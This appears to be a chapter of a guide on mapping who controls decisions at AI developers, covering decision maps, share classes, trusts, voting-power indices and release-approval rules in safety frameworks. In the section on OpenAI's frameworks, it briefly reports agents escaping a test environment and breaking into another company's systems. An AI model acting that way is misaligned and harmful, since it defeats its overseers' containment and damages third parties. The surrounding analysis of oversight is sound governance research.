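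An aid agency offers money that ministries want, which helps its researchers get interviews, but someone mapping an AI developer from outside usually has nothing comparable to offer. They may also stand to gain from a particular answer, especially if they are a rival, an investor or a campaigner. *DFID Drivers of Change* lists six types of question from the guidelines for the original approach, including one about DFID's own incentives. Anyone mapping a company should likewise state who is paying for the work and what they hope to do with it.

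### The decision map

Early Drivers of Change studies tended to describe political problems in general terms, without showing how particular people brought about change or prevented it. DFID's remedy was a framework for studying how political decisions are made, including the groups that press for a decision without making it and the struggles over carrying it out. A decision map is similarly specific. It has these columns:

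| Column | What it records |
|---|---|
| Decision | What the company decided, and when |
| Proposes | Who put forward the option that the others considered |
| Must agree | Whose approval the decision normally needs |
| Can block | Who else could stop it, with or without an official role |
| Depends on | Whose money, chips, data or skills it needs, and how easily the company could replace them |
| Evidence | The source, date and grade of every other entry |

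Anyone who must agree to a decision can also block it, so the fourth column lists only the others who can block it. These might include a board that does not vote on ordinary releases but has the right to stop one, or an engineer who controls the only system through which customers can reach the model.

Carrying out a decision sometimes needs a separate row from making it. If a board postpones a public release but staff keep using the model internally, the people who control internal deployment hold a power that the row for the release decision would not show.

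Each entry has one or more of three grades. "Stated" means that a document, such as a charter, contract or written policy, gives someone the formal authority, whether or not anyone has ever used it. The mapper should record the document's date, because companies revise their policies.

"Seen in use" means that on a known occasion the decision was held for that person or changed because of them. The evidence should be either a record made at the time or two or more accounts from people who did not get the story from each other. A signature on a list of approvals is not enough if the work would have gone ahead without it.

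"Disputed" means that credible sources conflict over whether someone has the authority. The sources may be two informants, or a document and an event. For instance, if a charter gives the board a veto but managers once released a model over the board's objection, the board's entry is disputed. The mapper keeps both pieces of evidence and notes what would settle the matter.

The grades are not ranked from weak to strong, because authority that someone used two years ago may have disappeared in a reorganisation, and a new charter may give a board rights that it will use next month. An uncorroborated claim from a single person gets no grade and stays in the mapper's notes as something to check.

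### An invented release, worked through

Larkfield is an invented AI developer. It released a model called Lark 4 on 12 May, although its staff had planned to run a second round of tests until 2 June to check whether the model could help with biological weapons. The mapper wants to know what happened between 28 April, when the first test results came in, and the release.

Larkfield's charter lets its board block any release. Its safety framework leaves the decision to the chief executive, who must first receive a recommendation from the head of safety. The framework does not cover what happens if the head of safety recommends against release. Larkfield rents nearly all its chips from one supplier. In political economy analysis, that dependence is a structure, the charter and the framework are formal rules, and the launch of a rival's model on 20 April is part of the "here and now".

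The mapper first interviews two former employees, who suggest others, and speaks to seven people in all. They describe an informal rule that the product team sets the launch date and the testers fit their work into the time that remains. The mapper asks each person to draw a Net-Map, and all seven give the head of product one of the tallest stacks, though the safety framework does not mention him. A launch plan he sent to the chief executive on 14 March confirms that he proposed the date.

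Two informants disagree about whether the head of safety agreed to the release. An engineer who has since left Larkfield says she refused to approve it on 6 May and the chief executive overruled her. A product manager who still works there says she asked for a three-week delay, then agreed to the release on 8 May after the company promised that the model would refuse detailed questions about viruses. If the engineer is right, the head of safety could not block this release. The product manager's account would mean that she won a concession, but nobody knows what would have happened if she had continued to insist on the delay.

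The mapper first writes down what the engineer and the product manager agree on: she objected on 6 May, and the company added the refusals afterwards. Then the mapper notes how each of them knows what happened and what might bias their account. The engineer heard about the refusal from a colleague, and left after a quarrel with the chief executive. The product manager was at the meeting on 8 May, but had a bonus that depended on the launch date. Both accounts have some value, but neither is enough to settle the question alone.

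When asked for records, the product manager produces a release checklist from 8 May, on which the head of safety wrote "approved with conditions". The engineer accepts that it is genuine, but claims that the chief executive had already told the head of safety the launch would go ahead whatever she wrote. The head of safety declines to be interviewed. The checklist shows that she signed, but the fourth column is about whether she could have stopped the release by refusing. The informants still disagree about that, so the mapper grades her entry as disputed.

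The mapper then shows a draft of the map to three of the informants, leaving out details that would identify the others. One points out that Larkfield had planned to launch on 5 May but lost a week because the supplier delivered chips late. Delivery records confirm this. The supplier's entry had been based only on the contract, and the mapper now adds "seen in use". The delay shows that Larkfield depended on the supplier, but not that the supplier was trying to influence the release.

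A full decision map would give this release a single row. Turned on its side so that the evidence fits, it looks like this:

| Column | Entry | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes | Head of product | Seen in use | Launch plan of 14 March; seven interviews |
| Must agree | Chief executive | Stated; seen in use | Safety framework; staff waited for his written approval on 9 May |
| Can block | Board | Stated | Charter; directors learnt of the release on 11 May and did not object |
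| Can block | Head of safety | Disputed | Engineer: overruled on 6 May. Product manager: agreed on 8 May in return for a concession. Checklist shows conditional approval. Her own account, or a message from the chief executive before 8 May, might settle it |
| Depends on | Chip supplier | Stated; seen in use | Rental contract; late delivery moved the launch by a week |

In October the head of safety refuses to approve Larkfield's next model, and the chief executive postpones it by a month. The mapper adds a row for that decision and marks the head of safety's power to block the model as seen in use. The head of safety's entry for May stays disputed, because she may have gained influence since then.

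## Charters, share classes and trusts: who has formal control

Most of the "stated" entries on a decision map come from the documents that create a company. In the United States the main one is the charter, which sets out the rights of each class of share. A company files its charter with the state where it is registered, which is Delaware for both Anthropic and OpenAI. A mapper reads the charter, and the prospectus if there is one, to find out who elects and removes the directors and who could change the rules for doing so.

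### Anthropic

Only one of the five share classes in Anthropic's prospectus is for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to seven founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
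| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Google, Amazon and other business partners | None on ordinary matters | Yes |

Class F is a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote however many Class A shares Anthropic issues, so the founders cannot lose their majority by raising money. Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, and the majority directs the share's vote. Any four founders can therefore decide a general shareholder vote, even if the other three and every outside investor disagree.

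The founders control far more of the company than they own. Financial Express lists their Class A holdings, which come to about 1.7 billion shares, including some options and shares that Dario Amodei votes by proxy. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion when trading opened at $111.50 a share, which implies roughly 18 billion shares. On that estimate, the seven founders held a little under a tenth of the company.

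Not everyone called a co-founder of Anthropic has a vote in Founder LLC. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that the prospectus leaves out Mann, although Anthropic says "it's still fair" to call him a co-founder. Someone mapping power from press profiles could easily have assumed that he had a vote.

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of three directors. According to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, two of those seats were for Dario and Daniela Amodei and the third director had not yet been named. The trust fills the other four seats. It is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. Its trustees in 2026 included Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve.

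The trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). It would have to persuade the directors it elected, or replace them with people willing to act. Four directors can outvote three on an ordinary motion, but Gioino (2026) reported in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, before the prospectus appeared, that certain board decisions needed a larger majority. A map should therefore list the trust as able to block or force a decision only through the board, and only where four votes are enough.

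Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because the trust elects most of its board, and this exempts it from some requirements. A Reuters report carried by KSL says that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and corporate governance committee, which would otherwise have had to consist of independent directors. Such committees normally recommend board candidates but don't elect them, so they belong in the "proposes" column.

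### Who can overrule the trust

The answer to who formally controls Anthropic seems to have changed in 2026. In May, Fried and Reiter (2026) wrote in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that a supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders could dismiss the trustees. They called this power a kill switch, while Anthropic called it a failsafe. The company had not published the full details, and outsiders worried that Google and Amazon might hold enough shares to use it.

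Under the prospectus, those two companies get Class N shares, which have no ordinary votes. The shares generally become Class A if sold to an unrelated buyer, so a sale would create new votes and reduce the voting power of other Class A holders, but not that of the founders.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the prospectus in his newsletter thezvi, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees would use their Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the Class A shares they have pledged to charity. If he is right, the people who can overrule the trust are largely the people it is supposed to oversee. They would still need to agree with one another, and an employee who has given away much of their stake may care less about profit than an outside investor.

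Other changes to the structure are also difficult to make. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that they need substantial agreement from several parties. This requirement protects the trust from a hostile shareholder, but it would also make a badly designed trust hard to repair.

### What happens as the founders leave

A founder leaves Founder LLC if they quit Anthropic, die, sell too many shares or are removed for cause. The Class F share starts to expire only when two or fewer founders or their successors remain. If Founder LLC fell to three members, two of them could direct 50.1% of the votes. Control therefore becomes concentrated in fewer people before the arrangement ends, unless successors replace the founders who leave.

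Once the Class F share is gone, the Class E shares expire too, and the board divides into three groups of directors serving three-year terms. Since shareholders would then elect only some of the directors each year, a buyer could not quickly replace the whole board. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. The prospectus also covers what happens if the Class T share passes to someone who is not committed to the company's mission. The directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but the new holder could choose directors who read them narrowly.

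### OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of the equity in the company it controls. It separately holds Class N stock, which gives it power over the board. Anthropic also has Class N shares, but they carry no ordinary votes.

The OpenAI Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake in the company and keep control, as Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, written with Orson Aguilar. Both belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than fifty nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups that asked the US markets regulator to make OpenAI disclose the risks of its structure. They worry that investors will buy shares without realising that the charity controlling the company has to put its mission ahead of the share price.

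The Foundation's powers are unusually well documented because state officials had to review them. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California regulate charities in their states. When the company reorganised in October 2025, it signed a memorandum with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Stokel-Walker reports that the memorandum confirms the Foundation's power over the board and lets its safety committee halt a release. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, also required that on safety and security questions, directors consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

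That is stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation, whose directors balance several interests. Its effect depends on which decisions count as safety questions. According to Bracy, the company's articles give the Foundation sole authority over "safety and security decisions" but do not define the term. Suppose staff want to launch a chatbot feature that may make some users dependent on it. The directors must ignore the revenue if they treat this as a safety question, but can weigh it against the harm if they treat it as a product question. Whoever classifies the feature has the kind of agenda power that Bachrach and Baratz described.

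The Foundation and the company also share most of their directors. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino in an interview that Altman chose the current board and that its members are probably "not going to do anything crazy". Directors who sit on both boards would have to use the Foundation's power of removal against themselves. Two members of the Foundation's board do not sit on the company's board. Zico Kolter chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, appointed in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as an observer without a vote.

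OpenAI filed its listing documents confidentially, so they are still secret, Eadicicco and Duffy (2026) report in *OpenAI files for IPO*. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* explains that OpenAI must publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. Until then, a mapper can grade the Foundation's power over the board as "stated", but has no prospectus showing what OpenAI has promised its investors. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it doesn't have to publish much.

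The two attorneys general also hold power over OpenAI's structure. Fried told Gioino that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify the 2025 agreement, should the structure make it hard to list at a good price. Investors would then need the attorneys general's consent, among other things, to weaken the Foundation. Bonta's office has also confirmed to EyesOnOpenAI that it is investigating OpenAI.

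### Companies that their founders control

Meta has a simpler arrangement, in which Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten. Mark Zuckerberg owns most of Class B, which gives him around 60% of the votes although he owns well under a fifth of the company. He can elect the whole board and defeat any shareholder proposal. According to The Straits Times, this control let Meta spend years resisting shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, before it agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue.

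At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of the votes, through shares with ten votes each. Neither has a majority alone, so they are certain to win a vote only if they vote together. Both gave up their executive posts in 2019 but kept their votes. No outside body elects the leaders of Google DeepMind.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's managers spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that one idea was a structure used by nonprofit groups, because the founders thought that no single company should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year without granting DeepMind a separate structure. A mapper should therefore distinguish between independence that a parent company allows and independence that it cannot take back. Alphabet may leave DeepMind's leaders alone on most questions, but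 it has kept the right to overrule or replace them.

Elon Musk's xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation, a legal form with a public purpose, and became an ordinary corporation about a year later, according to slides for a law class (Gadinis, 2026). SpaceX now owns xAI, so SpaceX's board is the one that matters. The Straits Times reports that SpaceX's listing concentrated power with Musk, who is also its chief executive. Microsoft has a single class of ordinary shares and no founder with a majority, so its directors depend on large investment funds for re-election.

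Much less is known about DeepSeek, which has published no prospectus. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, his hedge fund. Press reports from early 2025, based on Chinese company records, put his stake at about 84%, though later investment may have reduced it. Ownership records do not show private voting agreements or instructions from officials, so a mapper can list Liang as the person with formal control but should leave the government's entry blank until there is evidence for it.

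| Developer | Who can choose the directors | How | What could end this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust chooses four, the founders three | Class T and Class F shares | The founders and employees can overrule the trust; Class F expires as founders leave |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Class N stock | A change to the terms agreed in 2025 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Shares with ten votes each | He sells or converts enough shares |
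| Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin choose Alphabet's | Shares with ten votes each | They disagree, or sell enough shares |
| xAI | Elon Musk chooses SpaceX's | Voting control of SpaceX | He gives up enough votes |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | Majority ownership, as of early 2025 | He sells enough of his stake |

Many investors object to arrangements that separate votes from ownership. *Misalignment Under the Radar* (2024) mentions an earlier analysis in which companies with both dual-class shares and a staggered board had lower returns than the main stock indices. This does not show that the voting rules caused the low returns. Anthropic also does not plan to have both at once, since its board becomes staggered only after Class F is gone. A mapper who checked only for shares with extra votes would miss golden shares and the other devices the paper describes, which insiders can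 use to keep control without selling a second class of stock.

### Measuring power in a vote

A holder's percentage of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf showed this for the county board of Nassau, New York, whose six members had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes. A motion needed 58 of the 115 votes. Any two of the three members with the most votes could pass one, and the member with 21 votes could never change the outcome.

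Banzhaf's index counts how often each voter is decisive. First, list every combination of voters that has enough votes to win. A voter is decisive in a combination if it would lose without them. The voter's index is then:

Index = number of times this voter is decisive ÷ number of times all voters are decisive

OpenAI's equity after its October 2025 reorganisation illustrates the method, though later funding rounds will have changed the figures. The Foundation had about 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors about 47%. Suppose each group voted as a bloc, with one vote per percentage point, and a motion needed more than 50 votes.

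| Blocs in favour | Votes | Who is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation and Microsoft | 53 | Both |
| Foundation and the others | 73 | Both |
| Microsoft and the others | 74 | Both |
| All three | 100 | Nobody |

Each bloc is decisive two times out of six, so each has an index of one third, and the bloc with 47 votes has no more power than the one with 26.

The result depends on who votes together. If the employees and other investors split into groups with 24 and 23 votes, the Foundation's index falls to 3/12, Microsoft's rises to 5/12, and the two groups get 3/12 and 1/12 respectively. Microsoft has only one more vote than the Foundation, but that vote gives it the 51 needed to win with the group of 24, while the Foundation and that group would have only 50.

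The election of OpenAI's directors is different, because the Foundation's appointment right lets it win alone and nobody can win without it. Its power index is therefore 1 and everyone else's is zero. Bracy describes its control over the board as "almost complete", so there may be exceptions in the detailed terms, but anyone who looked only at the equity figures would badly misjudge who controls the board.

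Anthropic's Class A holders are in a similar position on general matters. Their index is zero because their 49.9% can never change the outcome if Founder LLC votes its 50.1%. Within Founder LLC, a founder is decisive when exactly three of the other six are in favour, which happens in 20 of the 64 ways those six can vote, or about 31%. The same is true for all seven founders, so each has an index of one seventh.

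Alliances also affect voting power here. The Amodeis are brother and sister, and if they always voted together they would need only two of the other five founders to join them. Their joint index would be one third, compared with a combined two sevenths for two founders who vote separately. There is no public evidence that they vote as a pair, but a mapper could ask former colleagues.

The same calculation applies to Anthropic's board, where four votes out of seven also decide. If the four directors elected by the trust always vote together, they have all the power. If all seven directors vote independently, each has a power index of one seventh. The trust's hold on the board therefore depends on whether its appointees act as a group. Directors owe their duties to the company, so these appointees are not the trust's delegates.

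The index's main weakness is that it treats every combination of votes as equally likely. People who have worked together for a decade don't vote at random, and a founder whom the others trust on technical questions may sway several of them. The index misses this influence, but it is useful for identifying anyone whose vote can never change the result.

### Whether trusts and foundations help

The trust and the Foundation are both meant to protect a mission from investors. Fried and Reiter call the people who do this "guardians". Critics usually say that guardians will do too little, because the company needs money from investors, goodwill from partners, and staff who are often paid in shares. Fried and Reiter acknowledge this risk but argue that guardians may also do too much. Nobody can dismiss the guardians, and nothing rewards them for pursuing the mission well, so they can harm both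 investors and the mission.

Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For about twenty years the two sides settled their disputes in private. Then in July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that they would not renew the licence of the company selling their ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several US states sold their holdings in Unilever, and its market value fell by billions of dollars. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, against the directors' wishes.

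Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's board made a similar mistake when it tried to dismiss Altman in 2023. But Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to worries about safety. If so, the dismissal is weaker evidence of how guardians pursue a mission. The ice cream case is also limited evidence, because a large company's share price moves for many reasons and a dispute over a licence is unlike a decision about a dangerous model, which might cause irreversible harm. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

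By their argument, Anthropic's trust was the better design because investors could get rid of it. Fried told Gioino that this gives the trustees some power, "but they can't go too far". The drawback is that trustees who fear dismissal may give way when they should not. The prospectus also weakens the case for this design if Mowshowitz is right about who can overrule the trust, because founders and employees may want different things from investors. They might tolerate a costly delay that investors would have punished, or protect a release that the trustees thought reckless.

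After OpenAI's crisis, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar in Texas, told Stokel-Walker that Anthropic's trust is a gamble on the character of five people, and that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Mowshowitz objects that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

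Aprill considers the 2025 terms for OpenAI's Foundation stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But she also worries that directors who sit on both boards will find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Critics note that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. Fried thinks this matters little, since the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety. The overlap between the boards seems the more serious weakness, because a right to overrule the company means little if the same people sit on both boards.

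Even a perfect guardian could restrain only its own company. Fried and Reiter expect rivals without guardians to take up any profitable work that a guarded company abandons. Of the six developers in the table above, only Anthropic and OpenAI have guardians. A delay at either company could still give regulators or researchers more time, but much of the benefit would depend on what the other developers did meanwhile.

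### Whether anyone will use a right

A reader of Ben & Jerry's founding documents in 2019 could not have predicted the company's 2021 quarrel with Unilever, or that Unilever would eventually get its way. By 2019 the directors had held the same rights for almost two decades, and the quarrel arose because a new chair had different priorities.

Charters also leave out many of the most important decisions. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had found nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly required managers to defer to the board on whether to release a powerful and possibly dangerous model. The trust elects most of the directors, but anyone mapping power at the company still has to find out whether managers would consult them about such a release.

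A formal power can also exist long before it has much effect. Anthropic created its trust in 2023, but directors appointed by the trust became a majority only in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, sets out this history in an online review of the trust's influence. On a decision map, the trust's right to elect directors is now "seen in use". Its right to remove them should stay "stated" until there is evidence that the trust has dismissed a director, or that a director changed course to avoid dismissal.

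## Published safety frameworks: who approves a release

Charters leave most decisions about particular models to managers. A developer's safety framework supplies some of the missing detail, usually including the steps before a release and who takes the last one. Its verbs help show who holds power, since a body that "recommends" or "reviews" may have no right to refuse a release.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and improving AI itself. A model reaches "High" if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release and for a Critical model during development.

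Before a release, staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper testing, such as trials by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also receives a report on the planned safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision.

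The group has less power than its place in this sequence suggests. The chief executive or his delegate appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can decide without it. OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster". On a decision map it belongs under "proposes", since nobody needs its agreement. It has some control over the agenda, because it decides whether the framework applies to a model when that is unclear. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits on sensitive information, so former staff may know of times when the chief executive overruled it.

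The Safety and Security Committee has a stronger position. Under the 2025 framework, this board committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI's later agreement with California also lets the committee halt a release, and Stokel-Walker reports that this power applies even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee therefore doesn't have to show that managers broke the framework. But it has to hear about a release in time, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) commits the company to little on this, saying that safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. On a map, the committee's power to halt a release is "stated".

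Parts of the framework are out of date. In 2025 OpenAI expected to revise it before any model reached the Critical level. Under the framework, the company should halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. By August 2026 OpenAI thought its upcoming model Astra might have crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it was still rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The approval path seems to have lasted longer, since Stokel-Walker was still describing it in November.

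OpenAI's rules on internal deployment are scattered over several documents. The 2025 Preparedness Framework covers agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) that substantially extend what AI can do, even if only staff use them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, welcomed its attention to misaligned models in internal use but objected that it was not much of a commitment, because OpenAI had not stated how certain it must be that safeguards work. Of the three High thresholds, only the one for cybersecurity explicitly requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal deployment.

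OpenAI tightened these rules after its agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A model now has to pass one safety review before staff can use it for practical work and another before release. OpenAI also monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. It has not published who signs the internal review, so anyone mapping who decides should leave that entry blank.

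OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI was still working on a framework for producing this documentation.

### Anthropic and the pause pledge

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to send their decision and the evidence to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the policy did not require either body to agree. The board could have used its ordinary authority over the company's officers to stop a release, but only if the directors understood the material and acted quickly. Jared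 Kaplan, a co-founder, became the Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, so both people making the decision were founders.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and removed its best-known promise, which was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may lose the lead to a less careful rival. The argument against it is that every developer can say the same, and if they all do, nobody will pause. OpenAI has a similar but milder provision. It may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, but only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

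Anthropic's change also affects who has real authority. Under the old pledge, bad test results and missing safeguards were enough to require a pause. Now somebody must also judge how far ahead of its rivals Anthropic is. The board will probably depend on the managers' estimate, so someone mapping the company's decisions should find out who makes that estimate and whether anyone else checks it.

The new policy relies more on public reporting. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and the protections against them, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned improvements. Risk Reports also cover internally deployed models if Anthropic judges that they add significant risks beyond those of its public models. Outsiders may therefore learn about an internal model without learning who let staff use it.

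### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other developers' 2025 frameworks are vaguer about who decides. Anyone mapping them would need to check each entry against any later revision.

| Developer | Who approved a release | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (September) | The "appropriate" corporate governance function | Covered if large-scale and the model could greatly speed up AI research |
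| Meta (February) | A leadership team, after specialists had reviewed the risks | Limits on staff access to high-risk models, but no separate approval |
| Microsoft (February) | The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | No separate approval |
| xAI (August) | Nobody specified; "risk owners" were responsible for particular risks | No separate approval |

An earlier version of Google's framework, from February 2025, listed three councils as examples of bodies that might approve a response to a dangerous capability. Two were inside Google DeepMind and one was at Google. The framework did not specify whose decision would stand if they disagreed, for example if DeepMind's councils wanted to hold back a model and Google's wanted to release it.

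Microsoft's approval process is clearer, but the executives who approve a release also judge whether its benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Nobody in the published procedure has the sole job of arguing for caution. At xAI, a risk owner might be able to stop a release or might only be able to write a report about it. An interviewer could ask former staff what happened the last time a risk owner objected.

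### How outside studies score the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, December 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria are based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs these tasks.

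Anthropic had the highest overall score, with 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, had the lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best practice found anywhere on each criterion:

Company's score = sum of (weight × company's score on each criterion)

Peer ceiling = sum of (weight × best score of any company on each criterion)

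Suppose there were only two equally weighted criteria. If one company scored 80% and 0% and another scored 0% and 60%, their totals would be 40% and 30%, but the peer ceiling, which averages the best score on each criterion, would be 70%. The study's actual ceiling was 54%. For governance alone, the ceiling was 75% against a median of 20%, the largest gap of the four areas. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow governance practices from older industries but may still have to invent methods for analysing AI risks. The ceiling shows that at least one company had managed each practice, but it doesn't prove that one company could manage all of them together.

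Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve companies a median score of 0% for having an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic received 75%, and Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each received 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Seven companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors. The study also found that most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including pauses, and left unclear who made the final decision or could veto it.

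These scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company could gain marks for describing a risk officer whom managers ignore, or lose them for failing to document a powerful safety chief. The benchmark also comes from earlier work by some of the same researchers, and another group might choose different weights. Still, the low governance scores are good evidence that outsiders cannot learn from most of these documents who approves a release.

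The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, grades companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index. A panel of experts assesses six areas, including safety frameworks, governance and accountability, and current harms. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received C+ overall and Google DeepMind received C. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu received D, and Alibaba received D−. Like SaferAI's study, the index ranked Anthropic first, but its grades combine published policies with other evidence, so they are little help in understanding any one approval path. Both assessments predate Anthropic's removal of the pause pledge.

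### A test that a framework can fail

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a simpler test. They want every developer to answer in public who inside the company can stop a model, who outside checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds new AI faster than people can check it. Each answer must contain four things:

- a named person who owns the decision, since a title or a committee is not enough;
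- the date on which the arrangement took effect or will do so;
- a number that someone else can verify, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
- a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or an honest statement that nobody has done either.

An answer that lacks any of these counts as a non-answer. Applied to two frameworks, the test gives these results:

| Requirement | OpenAI, 2025 framework | Anthropic, 2026 policy |
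|---|---|---|
| Named person | Partly: the chief executive is easy to identify, but a delegate is not | Partly: the policy assigns decisions to posts rather than named people |
| Date | 15 April 2025 | 24 February 2026 |
| Number | Missing: no count of challenged, changed or reversed decisions | Missing: no such count |
| Stop used or tested | Missing: no record of a reversal or test, and no statement that there has been none | Missing: no such record or statement |

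The numbers in OpenAI's framework define how much harm counts as severe. Readers can't tell from them whether the chief executive has ever rejected the advisory group's advice. OpenAI could fill this gap without revealing anything about its models. For example, with invented figures, it could state that the group had reviewed 30 releases and that OpenAI had changed six of them in response to the group's questions.

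Other statements by OpenAI bring it closer to passing. In November 2026 the company wrote that it had paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, but it did not say who had made those decisions. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president, as saying that staff could not continue their training runs until the runs met new requirements, however long that took. She was clearly authorised to explain the halt, but she may not have been the one who ordered it.

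The question about outside checks is harder for both companies to answer. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no developer that had described who outside the company could stop anything. OpenAI might point to the Safety and Security Committee, since it belongs to the nonprofit parent. That answer would be fair in law but weaker in practice, because the parent and the company share most of their directors.

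Outside assessors have even less power. Altman promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access", and in November OpenAI announced that staff from four research organisations would work as "embedded assessors". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Better access would help assessors warn the committee or the public, but they still could not block a release.

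A good objection to the test is that a person whose name is attached to every decision may choose whatever is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who lowers his death rate by refusing the sickest patients. An executive might similarly block useful models or pass every difficult choice to a committee. Counting stops can also mislead, because a developer with many stops may have watchful reviewers or may let bad proposals get too far. Managers who want a higher count can also submit plans they expect to be stopped.

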